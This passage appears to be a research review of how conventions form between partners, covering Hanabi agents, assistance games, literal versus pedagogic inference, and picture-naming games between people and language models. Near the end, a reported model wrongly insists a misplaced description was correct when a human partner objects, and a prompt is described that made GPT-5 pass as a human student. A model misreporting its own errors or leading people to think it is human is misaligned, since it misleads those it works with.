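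The method can also build conventions in a fixed order. A level 1 agent takes hints literally. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can assume that hints are meant to be useful. A level 3 agent does the same with level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that each starting assumption leads to exactly one strategy, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions, apart from errors in training.

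These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

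The SAD agents had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The cross-play column covers only partners trained with the same method. Other-Play agents tended to use number hints to mean "play this". When paired with an agent that had learned to hint colors instead, they averaged only 4.05 points.

### People as partners

Hu and colleagues (2020) also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they ran out of lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

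People do not necessarily prefer to play with an agent that scores higher. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows handwritten rules and uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). It averages 23.0 points when it plays with copies of itself.

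The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Three players reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were:

| Player | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
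| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent more than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes its partners have also prepared to play with strangers. Human players more often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Experts therefore start with more expectations than novices do, and the agent keeps violating them.

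Experts can have the same trouble with other people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a test in which strangers played either with experts, who had played for more than 500 hours, or with AI agents trained with human data. The agents were better partners overall. Experts seemed to do better with other experts than with the agents, though each group played few games.

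### Separating rules from conventions

After losing the green 5, Ben has to rethink what Ana's color hints mean, but he doesn't have to relearn that a 2 goes on a 1 or that each color has only one 5. A neural network that has learned the hint conventions and the rules together may have no easy way to change the conventions without disturbing what it learned about the rules.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divided their agent's knowledge into the rules of the task, which stay the same for every partner, and the conventions it has formed with one particular partner. When the agent meets someone new, it keeps the rules and learns new conventions. It can reuse conventions when it moves to a similar task with a familiar partner, much as people coordinate better in a new sport if they play it with an old friend.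 Fukushima and Puphal report that the agent's conventions did transfer across tasks. Shih and colleagues also tested whether pairs of people carry conventions from one task to another.

Because Ben knows the rules, he can learn a lot from one mistake. Once he sees that the card was the green 5, he can rule out that Ana meant "play this", and if "keep this" is the only alternative, he has learned her convention. But he has already lost the card. Separating the rules from the conventions helps an agent learn about a new partner faster, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do at the first meeting.

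Many agents designed to cooperate with strangers also struggle to adapt to new partners, according to a 2023 study by Nekoei and colleagues cited in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

### Conventions that people write down

Many serious players start from existing conventions rather than working out their own from scratch. The community on the website hanab.live publishes and teaches a system called the H-Group conventions, from which players choose and combine techniques.

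Dizdarević and colleagues used this community's games to build standard test partners. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them through self-play with a KL penalty for moving away from the human style. Researchers who enter their challenge can train agents on 3,079 of the human games, and must register their experiment before playing 1,000 games with the test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues tested baselines for the challenge, including an Off-Belief agent and one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that existing methods still had great difficulty with it.

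The challenge measures how well an agent plays with members of one community who have studied the same system of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the system allows plenty of variety, but a beginner who has never heard of it might need a very different partner.

Fukushima and Puphal measured how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal hints and visible cards, then compared the average with how often the plays failed. They call the difference the convention gap. It was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 Off-Belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26.2 for people. The gap doesn't measure skill, since people had a larger gap than level 5 agents but averaged fewer points (18.52 compared with 24.16).

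At level 5, most of the gap came from cards that agents played immediately after a color hint. Based on the literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% did. People also used color hints this way. In addition, they used the finesse, which the agents hardly ever did, where a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. When people played a card that had received no hints right after a color hint about another card, the predicted failure rate was 69.6%, but the actual rate was 5.7%.

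Networks that imitated human games reproduced the conventions that people share with the agents, but not those that only people use. An agent could therefore play well with these networks and still misinterpret a finesse by a human player.

### Language models in Hanabi

Language models may know human Hanabi conventions from their training data, but they also have to judge whether their partner is using them. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in games with two to five players. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the best of these averaged about 15 points with software that helped them make deductions. Experienced people score over 20, and the best agents trained for cross-play score over 24. Ramesh and colleagues also found that training a small open model on Hanabi data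 brought it close to strong proprietary reasoning models.

Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi with three colors, three numbers and one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", but the player giving the hint did not. Under this principle, players hint only cards that will eventually be played.

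They also gave models the game with the pet. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would usually mean the cat, while GPT-5.2 called it natural for "on" to mean the dog. Models that wrote programs to play the game disagreed similarly. Some put the animals in alphabetical order and assumed that "on" comes before "off", which matches "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off". Each rule seems reasonable alone. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

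Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. The rate at which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned on the light for either animal, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

More capable models were not consistently better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never removed it more than 11% of the time.

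### What literal hints cost

Level 1 Off-Belief agents score about three points less than level 4 agents when each plays with partners of its own kind. Suppose a developer has to choose between level 1 agents and SAD agents for a group in which a fraction q of the pairings will be between agents from the same training run. SAD agents average 23.97 points in those pairings and 2.52 in the rest, so their overall average is 23.97q + 2.52(1 − q). This is higher than the level 1 agents' score of about 20.9 only if q is above roughly 86%.

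Literal hints are less safe with partners who don't take them literally. A literal agent may hint "green" just to share a fact, but a partner who uses color hints to mean "play this" will play the card. Level 1, which hints literally, averaged only 13.56 points with the imitation of human players. Level 4 averaged 16.76 with the same partner, so some knowledge of likely conventions helps even with strangers.

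Fukushima and Puphal estimated how much conventions add to the score by blocking them in level 5 agents. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a color hint, their average score fell by 2.03 points, and many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. When they could never play a card that hints had identified only by color, it fell by 5.77 points. The agents had no chance to retrain, so these figures probably overstate the lasting loss.

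Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling language models to avoid arbitrary conventions. With this instruction, every pairing among four models earned the safe 5 points in the pet game. But in a ten-round version, where partners had time to establish a code, the same instruction kept them playing safe in every round. It lowered the scores of Grok 4.1 Fast pairs from 95.8 points to 50, and of GPT-5.2 pairs from 82.7 to 50.

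If both players see the result of each round, trying a code scores more on average than playing safe over three or more rounds. The first guess scores 10 or −10, so 0 on average. If it is wrong, Bob can reverse his reading while Alice keeps hers, and every later round scores 10. This works only if just one of them switches. Over n rounds, the code's average total is 10(n − 1) points, compared with 5n for playing safe, so the two are equal at two rounds.

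## Robots that read human actions as deliberate signals

Hanabi players know what they are trying to achieve, and only the cards are hidden. An assistant often doesn't know the person's goal and has to work it out from what the person does. A person who knows this may choose actions partly for what the assistant will learn from them. Even walking around a lawn can then be a signal, and the assistant has to decide whether to treat it as one.

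### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its standard form, which researchers now often call an assistance game. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone act, assumes that they are acting well, and infers what reward they must be pursuing. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward

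R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to make θ clear and the robot has a reason to learn it, without any separate bonus for teaching or learning.

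In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this would conclude only that staples are worth more than paperclips, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

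In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Making one of each is therefore a signal that θ is in this range, and it works only if the robot knows the person is using it that way.

The opposite code for the other two choices would also be stable. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A person who values only staples would make two worthless paperclips and get 90 staples, because making two staples would leave them with only those two and 90 worthless paperclips. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so a pair that had settled on this code would keep using it, even though the natural code would give the person 92 staples.

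The natural code is better only because the person's own two items have value. Without that value, either code would work equally well, and the game would be a signaling game like Lewis's. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats such games as a special case of assistance games.

The players therefore face an equilibrium-selection problem, because the game has several stable solutions and both players must choose the same one. Jonnavittula and Losey, whose robot arm could take "up" on the joystick to mean the notepad or the marker, define a convention as the choice of one solution from several equally good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem to future work. Their method finds the best pair of strategies assuming that both sides can coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. They acknowledge that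 this is infeasible, since nobody can program the person.

### Actions that serve only as a code

A person's actions can be useful to a robot even when they make no sense as attempts to reach the goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person and a robot face several options that give a reward with different, unknown probabilities. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to take. Only the person sees whether it gave a reward.

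The person could use the suggestions only to report results, suggesting one option after every payout and another after every miss. Anyone who played this way alone would do badly, but a robot that knows the code learns the result of every round, so the pair can do as well as the best possible single player. A robot that had the code reversed would interpret every payout as a miss.

A more natural strategy is to repeat an option after a payout and switch after a miss, which also reveals every result. Chan and colleagues simulated a person who used this strategy for 50 rounds with four options. Compared with no help, a robot with the right model of the person raised their total reward by 3.75. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option and only occasionally chose wrong lowered it by 1.97.

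Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how fast a pair can learn to cooperate when what the person wants keeps changing. Their benchmark was about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and they measured how far the pair fell short of it in total. With general-purpose learning methods on both sides, the pair could keep its shortfall over T rounds to about T^(3/4). If the two sides agreed on a code beforehand, they could keep it to about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 without the code and 100 with it.

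In the faster method, the person and the robot first agree on a random string of human actions. When the robot needs a new rule for responding, the person performs this string and then spells out the rule in code. With ten possible actions and 10,000 rounds, the string is 2 × log₁₀ 10,000 = 8 actions long, and the chance that it ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. The signal is purely conventional, because any other random string would have worked as well. It is not known whether a pair can learn this fast without a prior agreement.

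### Literal and pedagogic readings

People seldom agree on a code with a robot in advance, so the robot has to guess whether they are trying to teach it anything. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human simply pursues the goal.
- The literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human chooses actions that will show the goal to a literal robot.
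- The pedagogic robot, which some researchers call pragmatic, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

One could continue with a human who teaches the pedagogic robot, and so on. In theory, a pair does at least as well at each further step, provided that both take it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a simulated person and a robot cook together, and only the person knows which of four recipes they want. They finished the right dish 97% of the time when the person chose actions to inform the robot and the robot expected this, compared with 46% with standard inverse reinforcement learning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games, and the simulated humans in its larger games also taught the robot.

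Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot is wrong about the human. In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may go on the grass, and it watches a person who can reach their destination equally well by the grass or the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time. If it is forbidden, they always take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely and then sees the person on the pavement. The literal robot calculates

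P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic person who may walk on the grass always does so, to show that it is allowed. The pedagogic robot therefore replaces the literal person's ½ chance of taking the pavement with 0, so when it sees someone take the pavement, it gives a probability of 0 that grass is allowed. If that person is literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot is certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed. The literal robot makes a milder mistake with a pedagogic person, who would take the pavement only if grass were forbidden. It correctly leans toward thinking grass is forbidden, but is less sure than it could be.

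This matters if the robot can ask. Suppose that asking costs 1 point and a wrong conclusion costs 4. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot would expect to lose 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 points by concluding that grass is forbidden, so it asks. The pedagogic robot never asks. Their average costs are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1 | 0 |

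If a wrong conclusion cost less than 3 points, neither robot would ask, and they would do equally well with either kind of person.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the same order in every game with a shared payoff, though some may tie. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

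The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic human.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for the literal human.

The human only has to teach well enough not to make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found a case of the middle inequality in simulations with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A simulated human showed a robot how to move around a grid. The robot took the demonstrations literally, but it did better when the human chose them to be instructive. In one example, a human who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited both of the good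 areas.

A literal robot working with a pedagogic person thus never does worse than a pedagogic robot working with a literal person. But which robot designers should build also depends on how many people are pedagogic. In the grass example, if a share p of people are pedagogic, the average loss is 0.75 − 0.25p with the literal robot and 1 − p with the pedagogic one, so the pedagogic robot is better when more than a third of people are pedagogic. Developers of language models face a similar choice, and some have released models that follow instructions more literally.

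### What people did when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on real behavior using demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for a 2016 paper. The participants moved through small grids of tiles in three colors toward a goal worth 10 points. Each color was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were 2³ = 8 possible rewards. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that someone else would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. People in the second group tended to visit more of the safe colors and to loop over safe tiles several times.

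The robots had to guess which of the eight rewards was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, although the theory predicts the opposite. This difference was not significant, so the data show only that the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage with the people it was designed for.

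One reason may be that some of the teachers didn't really teach. Only 70.0% of the people told to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, while 89.7% of the other group fitted the literal model better. Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which 70.0% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. They also believed their learner was a person, and people may teach a robot differently.

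### A better prediction can give a worse inference

As a possible remedy, Milli and Dragan tried a more accurate model of the human, which mixed the literal and pedagogic models. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the reward.

They also prove that a model can predict behavior better and still be a worse basis for inferring what someone wants. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it works equally well with nine requests to an assistant:

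| What the person wants | "Fix the typos" | "Tidy this up" | "Rewrite this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light correction | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A full rewrite | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In two models, A and B, people who want a light correction type "fix the typos" two thirds of the time and "tidy this up" one third of the time. Among people who want a rewrite, a third type "tidy this up" and two thirds type "rewrite this" in model A, and these proportions are reversed in model B. The probability of all nine requests is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ under model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ under model B, so the requests are four times as probable under model A.

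Now suppose an assistant has to infer what each person wants, and considers both wants equally likely in advance. The other two phrases give the answer away, so only the three uses of "tidy this up" matter. With model A, the assistant puts the chance of each want at ½, and the probability it gives to the three correct answers is (½)³ = 0.125. With model B, it gives 1/3 to a light correction and 2/3 to a rewrite, and the probability is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The published proof misprints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

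This example depends on the assistant's poor starting assumption that the two goals are equally likely, when six of the nine people wanted a rewrite. Model B's error happens to compensate for that assumption. If the assistant started from the true shares of 1/3 and 2/3, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. The general point still holds, because a model can be wrong about details that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, if it misjudges how often people type "please" by the same amount whatever they want, it predicts their wording less accurately but infers their goals just as well.

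It therefore makes sense to judge a model of people partly by how helpful an assistant it produces. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this with an assistance game based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant has to work out which of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities they are building. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player, most of which learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. They trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the other models.

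The model that best predicted real players' actions worked only by imitation. But its small errors built up, and after ten minutes it had finished only 41% of a house on average, compared with 80% for people. A model that combined imitation with planning was slightly worse at predicting individual actions, but finished 75%. Models that combined the two seemed to produce the best assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided the equilibrium-selection problem by fixing one model of the human, so the assistant only had to find the best response to that model. It then had to work with real people, whose habits might differ from the model's. Participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. If the assistant had built a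 wall too high and the person broke one block, it could take this as a correction and remove the other extra blocks.

### A limit on literal inference

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want, however clearly the person acts.

In one example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block, and then the robot adds the fourth. The goal is either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives the squat shape a probability of b.

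Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A literal person who wants the squat shape would always do this, but one who wants the L would do it only half the time, since they could equally well start on top. The literal robot's new probability for the squat shape is

(b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

The calculation is the same as in the grass example, with the squat shape in place of "forbidden", so b = ½ again gives 2/3. The result is below 1 unless the robot was certain from the start. Even a perfectly careful person might place a block at the side for either goal, so assuming that the person acts more carefully cannot raise the result. Lazarski and Fisac therefore call it an inference ceiling.

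The robot will put the last block at the side only if it assigns the squat shape a higher probability than the L. That requires 2b / (1 + b) > ½, or 4b > 1 + b, which means b > 1/3. If b is below 1/3, a person who wants the squat shape cannot get it. If they start at the side, the robot puts its block on top, which makes an L. If they start on top, the robot infers that they want the L and puts its block at the side, which also makes an L.

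The trap depends on the person having only one move and two places to put the block. Lazarski and Fisac leave out other moves, such as putting the block far away, because these would be very unlikely under either goal and would typically lead a robot to stop and do nothing. They also leave out speech. Unlike the builder, a user who wants only the spelling corrected can get out of the trap by saying so.

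### One round of reasoning about the robot

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a pedagogic robot that works out, before the person acts, what each action ought to mean:

1. It imagines a literal person and calculates what a literal robot would conclude from each action.
2. It works out how that literal robot would respond, allowing for some chance that it chooses the worse option.
3. For each goal, it finds the action that would get the person the best result from the imagined robot.
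4. If no two goals share an action, it takes each action as a signal for its goal.

Suppose b is 0.2, and each correctly placed block earns 1 point while each misplaced one costs 1. After a side block, the literal robot gives the squat shape a probability of 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. With the amount of randomness that Lazarski and Fisac use in most of their calculations, it then puts its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it wrongly adds another on top 12% of the time. The person can therefore expect these scores:

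| What the person wants | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| The squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the squat shape does better by starting at the side, and someone who wants the L does better by starting on top. If the person also reasons this way, a first block at the side means "squat shape" and one on top means "L", so the robot can be certain of the goal after one move, even if b was tiny.

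The person has a reason to prefer one opening move only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose the better option, it would finish the L every time, and both opening moves would score 0 for someone who wanted the squat shape and 2 for someone who wanted the L. If it made very few mistakes, the two moves' scores would differ so little that only an extremely careful person would reliably choose the better one.

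Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in what they call action-separable games, where each goal has at least one action of its own and taking that action still lets the pair earn as much as they could if the robot already knew the goal. The block game qualifies because a person who wants the L can start on top without reducing the reward. The office-supply game does not, because it has only three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and the person may have to give up some reward to signal that paperclips and staples matter about equally.

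For this class of games, the calculation is as easy as planning for a known goal. Lazarski and Fisac checked the block game for a range of starting probabilities and levels of human care. As the simulated person became more careful, the literal robot's confidence in the squat shape leveled off at 2b / (1 + b), while the pedagogic robot's approached 1. With less careful people, the gain can disappear. For b = 0.2, a side block would raise the pedagogic robot's probability for the squat shape only to 31% if the person chose between the two moves as randomly as the imagined robot chooses its response. The probability would rise to 95% if the person's choices were ten times as sensitive to the difference in score.

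The study had no human participants, and the proof assumes that the person teaches. The same game shows what happens if they don't. A literal person who wants the L starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the squat shape. With b at 0.2 and an accurate starting belief, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
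| Pedagogic robot | 60% | 100% |

This is the order that Milli and Dragan proved, with a tie in the middle. Here, the pedagogic robot does better overall only if more than half of people teach. In general, for b below 1/3, the share who teach must exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is about 98% when b is 0.01. The pedagogic robot is therefore riskiest when the literal robot is hardest to correct.

Lazarski and Fisac don't dispute the ranking, but they argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. A person who wants the squat shape can't learn to get it from the literal robot, because neither opening move will work. With the pedagogic robot, a person whose L went wrong can start on top next time. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses often and whose mistakes they can see, but it is weaker for a first meeting or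 a mistake the person doesn't notice.

The procedure also partly solves the equilibrium-selection problem. If both sides start by imagining the same literal person, they arrive at the same code without discussing it. Hanabi agents that build conventions up from literal hints rely on a similar idea. But the imagined person must have a reason to act differently for different goals. If both placements were equally good for both shapes, the literal robot would learn nothing from either, and every action would score the same in the third step. The procedure therefore cannot determine whether one lantern should mean land or sea, or what a label like "mode 2" should mean. The two sides still need a precedent or an agreement for those.

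## People and language models naming pictures together

Partners who start without a shared code can build one from precedents, as pairs of people do when they repeatedly describe the same pictures. In 2026, two research teams published versions of this task, known as a reference game, in which either partner could be a language model. Both teams found that pairs of people improved with practice, while pairs of a person and a model did much worse. Their results differed for pairs of models, which reached almost perfect accuracy in one experiment and became steadily less accurate in the other.

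### Ten tangrams with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, gave each pair ten tangrams that looked vaguely like human figures. On each turn, the director typed a description of one figure and the matcher tried to pick it out. Both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks, so a pair played 50 turns.

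The results cover 109 students. Some played with another student, and the rest played with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Jones and colleagues didn't tell the students which kind of partner they had. GPT-5 was set to a low level of reasoning and got the same instructions as the students, plus notes on how to format its answers. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with copies of itself.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per message, first block | Words per message, last block |
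|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 learned fastest. They got little more than half right in the first block, 86% in the second and 99% by the fourth, so they must have learned during the game which description went with which figure. Their messages hardly got shorter, though. Mixed pairs started at almost the same level, but still got about three figures in ten wrong in the last block.

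Jones and colleagues also measured how much of a pair's earlier wording survived from one block to the next. They divided the number of distinct words two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words in both combined, so "leaping dancer" and "dancer" would score 0.5. Human pairs rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. Mixed pairs started at the same level but reached only 0.30, while the pairs of copies ended at about twice the human score.

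People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. People mostly named something the figure looked like, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied heavily on the shapes and positions of the pieces. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions:

| Pair | Analogies | Geometric descriptions | Mixtures of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
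| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |

In the mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't take up. When people were directors, they kept more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed, whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. GPT-5 did the same with its copies. When it described figures to a person, however, the difference in how much it kept of successful and failed descriptions was not significant (p = 0.307). That doesn't prove there was no difference, but it suggests that a success with a person had less influence on what the model wrote next.

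### A prompt for humanlike descriptions

To test whether GPT-5's long geometric messages were the whole problem, Jones and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further during the game. They adjusted the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the messages resembled people's. A first description might start with "leaping dancer" and then list the positions of the head, arm and leg, and by the fifth block only "leaping dancer" would be left.

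The second experiment had 32 pairs of people, 39 mixed pairs with the original prompt and 39 with the new one. With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were no longer significantly longer than in human pairs. Analogies now made up 53% of the descriptions, and the model kept significantly more of a description when it had worked than when it had failed.

Accuracy improved too, though the gain over the original prompt was barely significant (p = 0.04). Human pairs were still much more accurate and reused more of their earlier wording. Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt used short messages and were highly accurate, but the researchers had tuned the prompt on exactly this kind of game.

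The new prompt also made the model harder to recognize as an AI. When GPT-5 had the original prompt, 12% of people thought their partner was human, but 59% did with the new one, which is no different from guessing. Someone could therefore play 50 turns with a partner that often misunderstood them and still think it was another student.

### Twelve baskets and free conversation

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used a game closer to the original, which was played with cards and a screen. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.) The director saw twelve pictures of baskets in a set order. The matcher saw the same twelve mixed in with six others, and had to put the right ones in the director's order. They could type as many messages to each other as they liked. They played four rounds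 in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time.

The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, so that it would answer about as quickly as a person. The study had 89 pairs, of which 32 were two people, 18 were two copies of the model and 39 were mixed:

| Director | Matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 points |
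| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

When the model directed a person, performance trended down by about 46 percentage points over the game. Pairs in which a person directed the model didn't get much worse, but they needed more words and more turns than any other kind of pair.

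In the transcripts, one human pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, after the matcher had contributed some of the wording. Another director called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which could help only a partner who had worked on it too.

In one pair made up of a person and a language model, the person had to describe a basket shaped like a rabbit facing the camera. The model asked whether it had little feet. In the second round the person called it the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again. The person then adopted the model's term and by the fourth round had shortened the name to "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model placed the right basket but mentioned the red eyes again when confirming.

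A person who was the matcher, with GPT-5.2 as director, had more trouble. One target was a rounded basket with a dark handle, which looked a lot like another basket in the set. The matcher asked several careful questions about the band below the rim and placed the basket correctly in the first two rounds. In round 3, the model described a basket with a cat's head on it instead. This was a clear description of a real basket, so the matcher typed "done", and neither side noticed the mistake at the time. In round 4, the model described another wrong basket. When the matcher objected that it was already in place, the model replied that this was correct.

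Mistakes of this kind were a large part of the collapse. After the first round, the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood every word would put them in the wrong places. In rounds 3 and 4, it also used more and more new wording, even for baskets the matcher had already identified. Some matchers who had asked questions at first seemed to give up asking them. People matching for the model rated how much the collaboration had improved at an average of 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.9 for people matching for another person.

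Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies confirmed almost everything at length, whether or not there was any doubt. One pair described a picnic basket in as much detail in the fourth round as in the first. In the third round, the director seemed to describe a different basket, but the matcher placed the right one. Zeng and colleagues could not explain this.

They also tried pairing GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, in one or two games for each arrangement. The first model named in each row below has one role and the second has the other:

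| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
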